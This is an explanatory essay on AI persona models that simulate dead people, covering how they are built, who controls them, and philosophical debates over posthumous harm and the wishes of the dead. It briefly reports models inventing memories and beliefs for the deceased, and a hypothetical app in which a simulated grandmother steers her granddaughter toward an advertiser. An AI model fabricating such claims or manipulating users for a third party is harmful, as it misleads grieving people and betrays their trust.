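# Whose wishes a model simulating a dead person should follow

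## Simulations of the dead and the people they affect

A persona model is an AI system that speaks as, or on behalf of, one particular person. When that person is dead, writers also call it a griefbot, a deadbot or a generative ghost. Enthusiasts built the first ones in the mid-2010s from a friend's text messages or a father's recorded stories. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, have since made them cheap and easy to build. Some persona models run privately for a single mourner. Others have imitated a dead singer on video platforms and a murder victim in a courtroom. The dead can't object to a model or correct it, and the people they leave behind may disagree about who should do so for them.

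Li and Lan (2026), in *Remember You*, interviewed 26 people who had talked with persona models for at least a month. In one case, from China, a 29-year-old woman showed an old photograph to the persona model of her grandmother. The model replied with a story about a windy day when her grandmother told her to put on a scarf, and she refused and wrapped it round her grandmother's neck instead. The woman could not remember any scarf. She began to wonder whether she had forgotten it or the software had made it up, and her grandmother was no longer alive to tell her. She had chosen the model's material herself, putting in warm memories and leaving out whatever she thought would shame the family. She valued the conversations, which she compared to a crutch.

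### How a persona model is made

The simplest method is to describe the person to a general chatbot and tell it to answer in character. Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, did this for 16 people. Each filled in a short form about a dead relative or friend, covering the relationship, the personality and the way of talking. An operator gave the description to OpenAI's GPT-4 and passed its lightly edited answers into a chat window. A model used this way has only the description and what it learned in training about people in general, so it fills the gaps with whatever is likely for a grandmother or a stepfather. One participant's simulated grandmother used several Spanish endearments, but the real one would have used only "mija". Another participant's simulated stepfather had the right background but used a greeting the man would never have used,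 and the participant could not get back into the conversation.

Retrieval software searches the dead person's letters, messages or recordings for passages that bear on the question. It may then return a passage unchanged. *Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) describes a chatbot that the futurist Ray Kurzweil built of his father Fred, which answers only in exact quotations from Fred's papers. Such a system cannot attribute new words to the dead person, but a sentence written about one thing can still mislead as the answer to another, and many questions will get no answer. Alternatively, a language model can write a new reply using the passages. That reply reads better, but it hides which parts the person wrote and which the model added.

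Any archive also records some parts of a person better than others. 張 (2026), in *逝者往生者的Ai數位分身一個正在2026膨脹的市場與它尚未定價的風險*, retells a Wall Street Journal story about Brian Dema, who loaded five filing cabinets of his late father's client notes, manuscripts and business papers, some 17,500 pages, into Anthropic's Claude and now asks the resulting "RichieBot" for business advice. A reader can learn a lot from such papers about how a man thought about marketing, but little about how he would have comforted a grandchild.

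Further training on the dead person's messages adjusts an existing model's internal numbers so that it gives higher probability to the words that person tended to write next. Eugenia Kuyda trained a neural network this way on texts from her friend Roman Mazurenko, who had died in an accident; *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) dates the bot to 2016. Such training captures a person's manner well, including pet phrases, spelling and the usual length of a reply. It is less reliable on facts, because the model keeps no file of messages that anyone could check an answer against.

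A cloned voice or face changes how a simulation sounds or looks, but its words come from another source. Michael Bommer, who had terminal cancer, recorded 300 phrases so that the company Eternos could synthesise his voice, and he separately answered questions about his life and views. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) note in *Beloved Afterlives* that the finished system combined the voice with the company's own model and outside language models, so his family could hear answers in his voice that he had never recorded. The cloned voice is not evidence of what he would have thought. Clones also need less material than they once did. DeepBrain AI's Re;memory service used to require a seven-hour session of filming and interviews, so the person had to be alive and agree to take part. The makers of Re;memory 2 say that photographs and short voice samples are enough for a talking video avatar, according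 to Dolejš (2026) in *AI už umí „oživit“ mrtvé*, and these could be used without the person's agreement.

Whenever one of these systems writes a new sentence, the sentence is a prediction. Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska, a Cambridge researcher, puts it this way in Scientific American's *AI Offers Digital Immortality for Deceased Loved Ones*: the software extrapolates the likeliest answer the person would give in a certain context. Customers often cannot tell how much of what they hear is prediction. Shi and DiFranzo went through the public pages of 93 products, including some for pets and some for living people. In 45 of them the output kept to scripts or recordings, and in four more it rested on identifiable sources. The other 44 left the matter vague or did not mention it. (The two researchers opened no accounts, so some products may explain themselves better after login.)

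### Speaking as the dead and speaking about them

The builder also chooses whether the system speaks in the first person as the dead person ("I love tulips") or in the third person about them ("Her favourite flower was the tulip"). Morris and Brubaker call these modes reincarnation and representation. The distinction also depends on whether the system uses the past tense, whether it goes by the person's own name or something like "Fredbot", and whether its rules let it claim to be alive.

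Third-person mode is often the more modest choice, but one of the sample sentences that Manning and colleagues give for it, "Jenny wants you to know that she misses you", credits a dead woman with a present feeling just as "I miss you" does. A first-person line from one of Fred Kurzweil's letters, by contrast, is entirely his own. Several people in the study also blurred the distinction between the modes when they began calling the third-person narrator "grandma" or "grandpa" as soon as it had introduced itself.

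### Aligned to whom

Engineers call an AI system aligned when it does what someone intends. For a persona model, whose intentions count depends on who instructs it, who corrects it and who can switch it off.

The instructions for a model simulating a dead person come partly from the provider, usually out of the user's sight, and partly from whoever writes the description of that person. The dead person's own messages are normally included as material to imitate, not as instructions. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024) illustrate the difference with an invented case in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*. Bianca uses a free, advertising-funded app to simulate her grandmother Laura. One evening, while Bianca is making carbonara from Laura's recipe, the simulated Laura advises her to order some from a delivery service instead. The advice serves an advertiser, though it comes in Laura's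 accent and even with her typing errors.

Users usually have to correct a persona model's mistakes themselves. "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way," one of Li and Lan's interviewees told the persona model of her father, judging it against her memory of him. Another interviewee left the mistakes uncorrected, reasoning that an uncle of that age would naturally forget things. So an error gets corrected only if the user notices it and minds. People who set up their own persona model can correct some errors in advance by testing its answers and adjusting them, but only while they are alive.

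Yet another party may control whether the model is shut down. In another of Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska's invented cases, a dying man, Henry, secretly makes a persona model of himself and prepays for twenty years. His daughter finds the conversations draining and his son never wanted them, but the company refuses to deactivate the model because its contract is with Henry. By contrast, a German press report said that Bommer's wife owned the system simulating him and would decide whether to delete it. A provider may not have full control either. Project December, an online service for simulating anyone in text, suspended operations after OpenAI, whose GPT-3 model it ran on, reportedly cut off its access over safety rules.

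### Four parties and what they can claim

Four parties recur in these disputes. The represented person is the dead person whom the persona model simulates. The estate is whoever holds that person's property and legal rights, whether heirs, executors or a company. The bereaved user knew the represented person, mourns them and talks to the model. The provider builds or runs the model, and can be anyone from a large AI company to a son with a transcript of his father's stories.

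Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska classify people by their relation to the data. The data donor is the person whose data goes into the simulation, whether or not they agreed to provide it. The data recipient has the data after the donor's death, typically because they corresponded with the donor. The service interactant is the person for whom the finished system is intended. One person can fill two of these roles. Joshua Barbeau was both recipient and interactant when he used Project December to simulate his fiancée, Jessica Pereira, eight years after her death, working from her old texts and Facebook messages. Shi and DiFranzo found no public evidence that Pereira had authorised the simulation.

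This division usefully separates possession of a dead person's data from legal authority over it. An executor can hold every legal right while the messages are on the phone of a fiancé who has no standing in the estate. The division also leaves some people out. In March 2024, videos in which a simulation of the dead Chinese singer Qiao Renliang greeted his fans spread on short-video platforms. His father, who had supplied no data and had no wish to talk to the simulation, protested that nobody had consulted the family and wanted the video removed.

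These parties also have different kinds of claims, which may rest on wishes, interests or needs. A wish is something a person wants, or wanted while alive, as Henry wanted his grandchildren to know him. An interest is something that makes matters go better or worse for a person, whether or not they ever thought about it. Bianca's grandmother died before the public had heard of such services, so she had no wish about them, but she arguably had an interest in not becoming a sales voice for takeaway food. Philosophers disagree about whether the dead have interests at all. A need is what someone requires to cope. One of Li and Lan's interviewees needed relief from her guilt at having once thought that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead, and talking to the persona model felt to her like being forgiven.

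A person's wishes can differ from their needs. A participant in Manning and colleagues' study worried about her brother, who was still asking, months after a death, how the dead woman could have done this to him. She feared he might question a simulation endlessly, because "no answer would ever be enough".

### Building it, letting it speak, ending it

Permission for a persona model involves three separate decisions: whether to build it, what it may say, and when it ends. Shi and DiFranzo object to the usual focus on consent for this reason. They argue that consent fixes authority when the system is created, but the system later changes models, passes to relatives and reaches new audiences.

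Most providers rely on the customer's claim to have the right to build the simulation. In Shi and DiFranzo's audit, 53 of the 93 products did this, and 14 emphasized people recording themselves or creating their own simulations before death.

Consenting to a simulation does not settle most of what it may say. Spitale and Germani give the example of someone who would not mind their family reading their diary after the funeral but would mind an AI using it to generate new statements in their name. Morris and Brubaker discuss parents who simulate a dead child. The system could keep the child the same age forever, or let the child grow up and develop opinions the real child never held. A list of forbidden topics cannot cover everything either. A person can leave instructions not to mention an affair, but a model might still infer from patterns in the data that the person was gay and reveal it,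 though they had hidden it all their life.

Ending a simulation is the last stage and gets the least attention. Only 11 of the 93 products described a clear process for impersonation complaints or takedowns, and only 15 offered a clear way to export the material. Yet when a simulation stops working, people can feel the grief of losing someone again, which Morris and Brubaker call "second death".

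Different people are well placed to decide whether to build a simulation, what it should say, and whether to end it. The person it represents, if asked in time, can say whether to build it. They can give only rough guidance on what it should say in conversations they will never hear, and they bear none of the daily burden by the time anyone wants to end it. Bommer welcomed his project, but his wife was unsure whether she would use it after he died. His permission was good authority for building the simulation, but it didn't settle whether she should keep it running.

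### What is on offer in 2026

Of the 93 products Shi and DiFranzo counted, 29 were services for simulating or preserving dead people, 24 were static memorial sites, and 17 dealt with pets. The remaining 23 were persona platforms, companion apps, and voice or image tools that customers can also use to simulate or preserve the dead. The researchers searched mainly in English, so the count misses much of East Asia, where some of the busiest markets are. Spitale and Germani report prices from a few dollars for a text session to thousands for a custom video avatar. Chinese firms have sold a moving, speaking picture for as little as 20 yuan, about three dollars.

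Companies dedicated to simulating the dead have struggled. HereAfter grew out of the "Dadbot" that the journalist James Vlahos made from about a dozen hour-long interviews with his dying father. It recorded people's stories while they were alive and later played relatives the recording that best fitted their question, for $3.99 to $7.99 a month or a single payment of $199.99. *用AI“复活”家人，似乎不是个好生意* (小金牙, 2026) reports that news of HereAfter's closure came in July 2026 and that customers had to email the company to get their recordings back. Relatives can keep the recordings but can no longer get answers by asking questions. StoryFile, which makes interactive video interviews, filed for bankruptcy protection in 2024 and is still operating. Eternos has renamed itself Uare.ai and now markets to living professionals who want to sell their knowledge through an AI double. You, Only Virtual still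 offers simulations of dead relatives, and its founder, Justin Harrison, made one of his mother, according to CNEWS's *«You, Only Virtual»* (2026).

Many mourners don't use these firms. Of Li and Lan's 26 interviewees, 20 had used a general chatbot such as Doubao, DeepSeek or ChatGPT, and 17 of those had used Doubao. The researchers recruited on Chinese social media, among people already discussing digital mourning, so the proportion may be quite different elsewhere. With a general chatbot, the bereaved user writes the description of the dead person, corrects the simulation and decides when to stop, within the rules the provider sets for all users. The rest of the family may never learn that the simulation exists.

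## Whether a dead person can be harmed or wronged

Someone who refuses to be simulated and then dies will never learn whether anyone obeyed. If a simulation can still harm that person, the refusal is a claim on their own behalf, and a mourner's comfort must outweigh it to justify the simulation. If nothing can harm the dead, any reason to obey must come from something else, perhaps a promise or the interests of the living. Philosophers have mostly discussed this question in relation to wills, funerals and slander, but nearly all their arguments also apply to persona models.

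Two invented cases illustrate the differences. Ruth writes to her son that she never wants to be simulated. After her death he builds a persona model from her voicemails anyway. It is accurate, and he shows it to no one. Karl never said anything about simulations. After his death his niece builds one and comes to believe from its replies that he prayed every night, though he was a convinced atheist all his life. Nobody else ever uses the model.

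### The Epicurean argument

The Greek philosopher Epicurus held that death is nothing to us, because, as Rubio quotes him in *Death's Shadow Lightened*, "when we are here, death is not". Epicurus was writing about death itself, but the same reasoning covers whatever happens afterwards:

1. Harm needs a subject: an event can be bad for someone only at a time when that person exists.
2. A person stops existing at death.
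3. An event cannot be bad for someone at a time before it happens.
4. So nothing that happens after a person's death harms them.

Premise 1 requires only that the victim exists when the bad effect occurs. *Posthumous Harm* (Heathwood, 2025) gives the example of a company that harms a child by dumping toxic waste near the child's future home two years before the child is born. Premise 2 assumes that there is no afterlife. If people did survive death as conscious beings, a simulation could harm them in the ordinary way, by making them miserable. Most defenders of posthumous harm reject Premise 3, which usually goes unstated because it seems obvious.

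Many people also believe that an event can be good or bad for a person only if it affects what they feel or notice. That is a separate claim, because a living person who never hears of a slander exists but does not experience it. The claim follows from hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain are good or bad for us in themselves. Heathwood points out that the two main rival theories of well-being allow for posthumous harm. On a desire theory, it is bad for people not to get what they want, whether or not they find out. On an objective list theory, some things, such as false belief, are bad for people whatever they feel or want.

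Thomas Nagel's essay "Death" (1970) contains a well-known counterexample to the experience requirement. A man's friends betray him, ridicule him behind his back and despise him while treating him politely to his face. He never finds out and never suffers for it. If harm must be experienced, nothing bad has happened to him, which most people find hard to accept. Nagel argues that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because betrayal is bad for us, not the other way round.

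Ernest Partridge, replying to Joel Feinberg in 1981, agreed that slandering a living person who never feels any effect is no different in principle from slandering a dead one. But he drew the awkward conclusion that neither victim is harmed. He suggested two explanations for why we think otherwise. We can't quite believe that the slander will never get back to the living victim, through a cold stare or a rejected job application, and we imagine the victim's point of view as if it included what we know as spectators. The first explanation is a good one, but it doesn't apply to the dead, so Partridge has only the second to explain why people also feel that slander is bad for them.

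However, Nagel's example does not by itself show that the dead can be harmed, because the betrayed man is alive throughout, which satisfies premise 1. Someone can accept that people can be harmed without feeling it and still deny that a person who no longer exists can be harmed.

### The living person as the victim

In two papers from the 1970s, Feinberg proposed that posthumous harm is done to the interest itself, which can outlast the person. An interest in one's good name, for example, can still be defeated after its owner has died. Partridge objected that an interest is somebody's stake in how things turn out, so once nobody is left to gain or lose, events still happen but no interests remain. Feinberg withdrew the proposal in 1984 because, in words Heathwood quotes, it made each interest sound like "a little person in its own right".

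Feinberg moved to the view that George Pitcher defended in "The Misfortunes of the Dead", an article of the same year. As *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead* (Hauskeller, 2017) explains, Pitcher distinguishes the dead person as they are now from the living person they once were. If I slander you after your death, I wrong the living person you were. Pitcher says the same about harm. He holds that an event harms someone when it is contrary to one of their more important desires or interests. People have desires about what happens after they die, so later events can go against those desires. The harm belongs to the time when the person was alive and had those desires.

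Pitcher's main example is the philosopher George Berkeley, whose son William died at 14. Pitcher asks us to imagine that William had an inherited condition that made an early death certain. Berkeley loved his son and wanted him to live, so it was a misfortune for Berkeley that William was going to die young, even if Berkeley did not know it. If Berkeley had died first, he would never have seen the death, but while he was alive he would still have been the father of a boy who was going to die young. Pitcher concludes that this misfortune would have been part of Berkeley's life.

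The inherited condition makes the example more persuasive than it should be, because it means something was already wrong while Berkeley was alive. Most events after a death are not settled during the person's life. When Ruth wrote her letter, her son might have had no thought of disobeying it. Pitcher has to say that even then she was a woman whose refusal would be ignored, and that this was bad for her during the years when she cared about that refusal.

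A few philosophers reject premise 1. Frugé (2022) argues that people can have well-being after they die, and that we must assume this to make sense of some of our most central moral practices. Daniel Sperling accepts premise 1 and tries to satisfy it by positing a non-material "Human Subject" that always exists and so can still be harmed. Heathwood asks whether the dead person really becomes such an entity, and how something without consciousness could be well or badly off. Most defenders of posthumous harm avoid these hard questions by siding with Pitcher.

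### Backward causation

Pitcher's view sounds as if Ruth's son could act now and injure his mother in the past, when she was alive. If the view required this, it would be false, because a cause can't come after its effect.

Pitcher replies by distinguishing causing something from making it true. He was writing during Ronald Reagan's presidency. If the world were destroyed under Reagan's successor, he says, that would make it true that Reagan was already the penultimate president during his own term, without doing anything to Reagan. In Heathwood's more everyday example, Mia puts out a cigarette and announces that it is her last, but five years later she smokes another. The second cigarette makes it true that the first was not her last, without changing how the first one burned. In the same way, Ruth's desire not to be simulated turns out to be a frustrated one because of something her son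 does later.

Hauskeller objects that if it was already true during Obama's term that he was the penultimate president, nobody could ever have become president after Trump, and everything would happen of necessity. Hauskeller thinks the future is open, so while Ruth was alive it was not yet true that her son would disobey. Heathwood's chapter contains an answer, which is that people who think the future is open can say a desire becomes frustrated only when the later event occurs. That position may have other problems, but it doesn't involve backward causation.

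James Stacey Taylor makes a different argument in his 2012 book, which Olick (2013) reviews in *Death, Posthumous Harm, and Bioethics*. Taylor accepts that later events can change how we may correctly describe a dead person. If proof emerges that a dead man committed a murder, we can say that he was a murderer all along. But Taylor holds that harming someone means causing them to be worse off than they were or would have been, and that no later event can do this to a finished life. Heathwood replies that if having a frustrated desire is bad for a person in itself, then Ruth was worse off simply because hers was frustrated, and nothing further has to be caused.

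That reply seems right if frustrated desires are bad for people in themselves, but Taylor, a hedonist, does not think they are. So the disagreement is about what makes a life go well, and the charge of backward causation adds little. Readers who think Nagel's betrayed man is fine already had a reason to reject posthumous harm, and those who think he is badly off need not worry about causation.

In 1987 Joan Callahan, another critic, raised a puzzle about blame. Suppose a negligent mortician buries a man who wanted to be cremated. If the man was harmed while he was alive, the mortician seems to be blameworthy years before doing anything wrong. Raymond Belliotti answered that the blame can begin with the act even though the harm occurred earlier. This answer is adequate. Callahan's more serious objections, both discussed above, are that the dead no longer exist to be harmed and that they experience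 nothing.

Persona models worsen a further difficulty with Pitcher's view, which is that the verdict on a person's life is never final. Hauskeller imagines writing a masterpiece that someone destroys after his death. Two hundred years later a hidden copy turns up and he becomes famous, and after another thousand years everyone forgets him. On Pitcher's view, the verdict on his life changes each time. Kultgen adds that small posthumous harms could in principle build up, over a long enough period, until a very happy person turned out to have had a life not worth living. Persona models make such a buildup easier than a one-time event like a funeral does, because they can produce false sentences every day for decades.

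A defender could reply that harms should be counted by desires, not by sentences. If Ruth had one desire, not to be simulated, the first conversation frustrated it and the ten-thousandth does not frustrate another. But this makes it hard to explain why anyone should switch the model off after the first day, unless Ruth also wanted any simulation to be as brief as possible, which she may have. A defender can also follow Aristotle, who thought that events after death might affect the dead, but much less than similar events would have in life.

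### Which desires count

David Boonin's *Dead Wrong* (2019) is the fullest recent defence of the view that people can be harmed by what happens after their death. An announcement from his department at the University of Colorado Boulder, *David Boonin's Book "Dead Wrong"* (2019), divides the argument into three claims. The first is that an act can wrongfully harm a living person without affecting their conscious experiences. The second is that, if so, frustrating a person's desires is one way to do it. The third is that, if the second is true, an act can wrongfully harm someone even if it happens after their death. Asker's *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires* (2024) states the underlying principle that an act harms a person if it makes false something the person wants to be true. In Boonin's example, Alice wants her ashes scattered on her favourite mountain, and after her death her husband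 flushes them down the toilet.

As it stands, the principle covers too much. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagines meeting a stranger who has what people believe is a fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to be cured. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit's knowledge. If every satisfied desire benefits the person who has it, the recovery made Parfit's life go better. He finds this implausible, and almost everyone agrees with him.

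Parfit's remedy is to count only desires about oneself or one's own life. Ruth's refusal easily passes this test, since it concerns who may speak as her. Her hope that her son will marry again probably does not. Another remedy is to count only aims, meaning things a person takes some step to bring about. Ruth's refusal passes this test too, because she wrote a letter. Mark Overvold's test is stricter and counts only desires for events that could happen only while the person exists. It excludes all desires about what happens after death, including Ruth's refusal. Overvold chose this test partly because he found it hard to see how anything after a person's death could serve their interests, so it is of little use as independent evidence against posthumous harm.

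In 2007, Douglas Portmore used this problem to argue against posthumous harm in general. He was sympathetic to desire theories in some respects, but argued that nobody had yet found a plausible way to count desires for posthumous prestige while excluding desires like the one about the stranger. He also argued that a credible desire theory must exclude desires that depend on the future in a certain way, and that excluding them rules out posthumous harm altogether.

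The second objection draws on the fact that people change their minds. Asker describes Chris, who for years wants to hear rock music on his fiftieth birthday. A week before the birthday his taste changes, and his friends play him easy listening. Surely they don't harm him by frustrating his old desire. But people also no longer have their desires about what happens after death once they have died. If Chris's desire doesn't count because he no longer has it, Ruth's doesn't count either.

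In his defence, Boonin first argues that many desires depend on their own continuation. Chris wants rock music played on the day only if he still wants it then, so if he stops wanting it, the desire lapses and cannot be frustrated. Desires about one's own remains, or about being simulated, do not have this condition. Ruth wanted her son to hold back whether or not she still objected after her death. Second, for living people who abandon an unconditional desire, Boonin distinguishes harm to a life as a whole from harm to the rest of that life. If Chris had wanted rock music whatever his later taste, his friends would make his life as a whole go slightly worse by not playing it, while making the rest of his life go better.

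Asker thinks the second part fails for people who believe that changing one's mind cancels the old desire. Chris's friends then do him no harm in either sense. Asker thinks it is better to count desires that last until the event or until the person loses them involuntarily. Someone who dies still holding a desire loses it involuntarily, so Ruth's refusal still counts, though it would not if she had dropped her objection a year before she died.

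Heathwood questions any such rule with the example of a six-year-old who wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday, but later loses the desire because of a blow to the head. He has not changed his mind, yet nobody would feel bound to take him on the ride. Unlike the child's whim, though, Ruth's refusal was an adult's considered view about her own life, and she held it until she died, so her desire counts if any posthumous desires do.

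It is less clear what the harm would then require of anyone. People care much less about past pains than about future ones, and one explanation for why we ignore Chris's old desire is that frustrating it would only add a harm to his past. If so, Ruth's son harms her, but the harm gives him no reason to stop. Heathwood doubts this argument, because it is not obvious that other people should discount a person's past harms, or that frustrated desires, like pains, matter less once they are past. Still, the argument shows that proving posthumous harm exists would not automatically give the dead a strong claim.

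The desire account gives weaker grounds for saying that Karl was harmed. He may have wanted his niece to know what he really believed, but he never said so, and he may never have thought about it. How anyone could establish such a wish is a separate problem. If he did not care, the false story frustrated none of his desires and so, on this account, did not harm him.

Objective accounts could reach a different answer because they do not depend on what Karl wanted. Kant wrote that a person who spreads an evil falsehood about him a hundred years from now injures him already. Barbara Baum Levenbook argues that degradation is bad for a person in itself, and supports this with the case of a woman who is sexually abused while in a coma. But saying that an atheist prayed does not accuse him of anything evil or degrade him. An account that covered every false belief about a person would also make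 every mistaken biography an injury. Peter Railton's objection applies here too, since something can hardly be bad for Karl if he would not have cared about it even when rational and fully informed.

### Reasons that do not depend on harm

Most people who doubt posthumous harm still think it would be wrong to bury a man who had asked to be cremated. Heathwood mentions several possible explanations that don't involve harm. Burying him might break a promise, violate a right, use his property without consent or follow a rule that nobody could want everyone to follow. It might also be wrong simply because it goes against his wishes.

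Promises are the simplest of these grounds. If Ruth's son told her that he would respect her letter, he made her a promise that covered the time after her death. If he ignores the letter, he breaks his word, whether or not he harms her. Hauskeller rejects posthumous harm but accepts posthumous wrongs for this reason, comparing wronging people to remembering them, which we can do after they no longer exist, and harming them to kicking them, which requires them to be there. This ground applies only if someone made a promise. A son who read the letter and said nothing would not have made one, and the company that runs the software may never have heard of Ruth.

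Taylor denies that anyone can wrong the dead. He thinks they have no rights left to violate, and he has a point that premise 1 counts against posthumous wrongs as well as harms. If a person must exist to be harmed, perhaps they must also exist to have their rights violated. This argument is weaker against promises than against the other grounds for thinking we can wrong the dead, because the duty to keep a promise began while both parties were alive.

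Taylor still tries to account for the common feeling that something has gone badly for the dead when their projects fail. He distinguishes a harm *to* a person, which makes their experiences worse, from a harm *for* a person, which thwarts their interests. Ruth's son's action is a harm for her but not a harm to her. Olick suspects that the distinction makes no real difference, but it has a practical consequence, which Taylor works out for organ donation. If taking organs from a dead person who would have refused does them no harm, then that mistake is no worse for the dead than leaving the organs of someone who would have agreed. The usual presumption of refusal then loses much of its support, and the need to save lives counts for more.

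Applied to persona models, Taylor's reasoning removes one argument for requiring consent in advance. Simulating someone who would have hated it would be no worse for that person than failing to simulate someone who would have loved it. For organs, Taylor still favours a procedure in which people record their wishes and others follow them unless there is good reason not to. Ruth's letter would count under such a procedure, though a serious need of her son's might override it. The procedure would not protect Karl, who recorded nothing. The comparison with organs is limited, because a transplant can save a life, while the benefit of talking to a persona model is much less certain.

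Partridge bases respect for the dead on the interests of the living. If Alfred Nobel's relatives had overturned his will and spent the money on hospitals, they would not have changed anything in his life. But if people generally ignored wills because the dead can no longer care, nobody alive could rely on making one, and Nobel might never have set up his prize. We all have plans that reach beyond our deaths, so we all have an interest in preserving the practice of honouring such plans. The same could hold for simulations. People who expect their families to ignore their refusal to be simulated may delete their letters or stop leaving voice messages, which would be a loss for their families too.

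Ruth's son could reply that he built the model in secret, so nobody's confidence suffers. Partridge can answer that he is judging rules, not single acts. A rule that let relatives ignore refusals whenever they could do so secretly would destroy people's confidence as soon as they learned of it. This is a reasonable answer, but it places the wrong in weakening a practice that everyone depends on, and many people will feel that her son has wronged Ruth herself. The argument also supports only a weak complaint on Karl's behalf. People have an interest in a general habit of describing the dead truthfully, but Karl had made no arrangement that his niece could upset.

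Karl has a stronger claim to have been wronged if there is a duty to remember the dead. A review reposted by Philosophy News describes Jeremy Wisnewski's view that we give the dead "a form of modest immortality" by meeting our obligations to remember them. The duty is presumably to remember the person who lived, and Karl did not pray every night. The niece meant to remember him but was misled, so most of the blame belongs to whoever built a system that invents a dead man's beliefs without warning her. Ruth's son failed to respect her, but he may still have met the duty to remember her.

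Some philosophers have applied this concern with remembrance to chatbots of the dead. In "Technology of the Dead" (2015), Adam Buben contrasts recollecting dead people with replacing them, and worries that an interactive imitation turns someone irreplaceable into a resource for the living. Patrick Stokes argues in "Deletion as Second Death" (2015) that the dead persist in a limited way in their online remains, which gives us some reason not to delete them. In later work he shares Buben's worry about replacement. Neither argument depends on the simulation being inaccurate, so Ruth's son could fail by Buben's and Stokes's standards even with a perfect copy, if he started treating it as a substitute for her. In "The Ethics of 'Deathbots'" (2022), Nora Freya Lindemann observes that earlier work had concentrated on the dignity of the dead, and turns to the dignity and autonomy of bereaved users.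 A person can accept her reasons for protecting users without deciding whether the dead can be harmed, but those reasons will not protect Ruth if her son is doing well.

### Interests that could outlast a person

Ruth and Karl said different things, and they also had different interests at stake. Four interests come up often with persona models, and the arguments about harm support some of them much better than others.

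Reputation is philosophers' usual example. Feinberg thought that people want to be well regarded for its own sake, not just to avoid hurt feelings or lost income. A public simulation that has a dead woman confess to a crime she never committed damages that interest. Pitcher and Partridge would both condemn it, though only Pitcher would call it a harm to her. The claim is weaker when the audience is smaller. If one niece wrongly thinks her uncle was religious, his reputation has hardly changed, though the mistake would be more serious if hers was the opinion he cared about most.

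**Privacy** depends less on the size of the audience. If a man hid an affair from his daughter all his life, a persona model defeats his purpose by telling her alone. He took steps to keep the secret, so his desire passes Parfit's test and also counts as an aim. Doctors' duty of confidentiality also continues after a patient dies, and people would tell their doctors less if it didn't, which supports posthumous privacy without relying on the desire theory. On most of these views, then, the dead have a strong claim to whatever they clearly meant to keep secret, even against a simulation that only one person will ever hear. On Taylor's view the secret is still a consideration, though a daughter's need to know some medical fact could outweigh it fairly easily.

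**Control of self-presentation** means deciding how one appears to others, and whether one appears at all. Ruth's complaint is of this kind, and it would stand even if her model said nothing false or secret. Making the model more accurate would not answer her objection and might make things worse. Older discussions of the dead say less about this interest, probably because nobody could make a dead person hold a new conversation. Someone who refused as plainly as Ruth did has a strong claim under the desire account, and a promise or Partridge's general practice adds to it. If a person said nothing, there may be no desire to frustrate, so Karl's claim against his niece's model is weak and rests mostly on the duty to remember him truthfully.

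**Unfinished projects** seem at first to favour simulation, since a persona model might complete a dead novelist's last book or keep a family firm going. Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead* discusses Mrs White, whose life centred on her business. On Pitcher's definition of harm, she suffers a misfortune if the business fails after her death. The article rejects that definition as "false and useless", but many people think such a failure would be bad for her. If they are right, saving the business ought to benefit her.

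In *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice*, Portmore (2007) distinguishes achieving a goal from getting its object as a windfall. A man who starts a company to become rich, goes bankrupt and then inherits millions has the riches but has not achieved his goal. Portmore also argues that success adds more to a person's welfare the more they have sacrificed for it, because it redeems the sacrifice. These claims concern welfare in general, and Portmore rejects the usual account of posthumous harm. But someone who accepts posthumous benefits could use them to distinguish good completions of a dead person's work from bad ones. A novelist who gave up ten years for a book and left it one chapter short might still achieve something if a model arranged her notes into an ending. If the model wrote the whole book from a title and a style, any success would be a windfall. If she had wanted the manuscript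 burned, finishing it would serve a project that was no longer hers.

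## What the dead person wanted and how anyone can know

Ruth put her refusal in a letter, so her son knew what she wanted. Few people leave anything that clear, so families and companies usually have to rely on weaker evidence. In Ars Technica's 2025 article *How to draft a will to avoid becoming an AI ghost*, Katie Sheehan, an American estate planner who reviews clients' plans every day, said she had yet to see a document that took AI copies into account.

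A statement is good evidence of what a dead person wanted if it describes the proposed use and the person meant others to act on it. A specific written instruction usually meets both conditions. A general refusal like Ruth's is less exact, but it covers methods invented after she wrote it. A limited permission is good evidence that the person accepted what it permits, but weak evidence that they opposed anything else. If a man lets his family hear his recordings and mentions nobody else, he may have meant to exclude strangers or may never have thought of them. Remarks in conversation depend on someone's memory and on the speaker's mood at the time. Silence is very weak evidence, because most silent people never considered the question. Contradictory statements have no fixed place in this ranking, because a later or better-informed statement sometimes gives a reason to discount an earlier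 one.

### Williams's deed and Kafka's notes

The comedian Robin Williams, who died in 2014, left unusually specific instructions about the use of his identity after his death. According to Harvard Law School's *Robin Williams’ Publicity Rights* (2015), his trust gave the rights to his name, signature, photographs and likeness to the Windfall Foundation, a charity he had created. The trust also bars the use of his image in advertisements and holograms for 25 years after his death. In the Bar Association of San Francisco's *Williams’ kids and wife continue the fight in San Francisco Superior Court*, the lawyer Mark Pearson describes the restriction as a ban on all commercial use. When it ends, the foundation may exploit the rights for the remaining 45 years of California's 70-year term.

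The deed also fits how Williams acted during his life. Pearson recalls that he rarely promoted products, objected to toys based on his character in *Mork & Mindy*, and quarrelled publicly with Disney in the 1990s over its use of his Genie to sell things to children. So the restriction probably reflected his own wishes and wasn't just a lawyer's standard clause.

Even so, the deed gives little guidance on uses where nobody is selling anything, such as a private persona model built by one of his children, or free fan videos like the AI clips his daughter Zelda has objected to. The 25-year limit also doesn't mean that Williams would have been happy to appear in a hologram show in 2040. He may have thought that the people who knew him would mind less by then, or that the charity would need the money. The trust was also meant to secure a charitable tax deduction, and would pass the rights to another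 charity if Windfall did not qualify, so some of its terms may reflect tax planning more than his feelings about his image.

Franz Kafka's instructions were even plainer, and his friend Max Brod disobeyed them. After Kafka died in 1924, Brod found two notes addressed to him. One asked him to burn all the diaries, manuscripts, letters and sketches unread. The other, apparently older, spared a few published stories, which Kafka was willing to let people keep but did not want reprinted. Brod published *The Trial* the following year and defended himself in a postscript, writing that he had told Kafka years earlier he would refuse any such request, and that Kafka would have chosen another executor if he had been serious.

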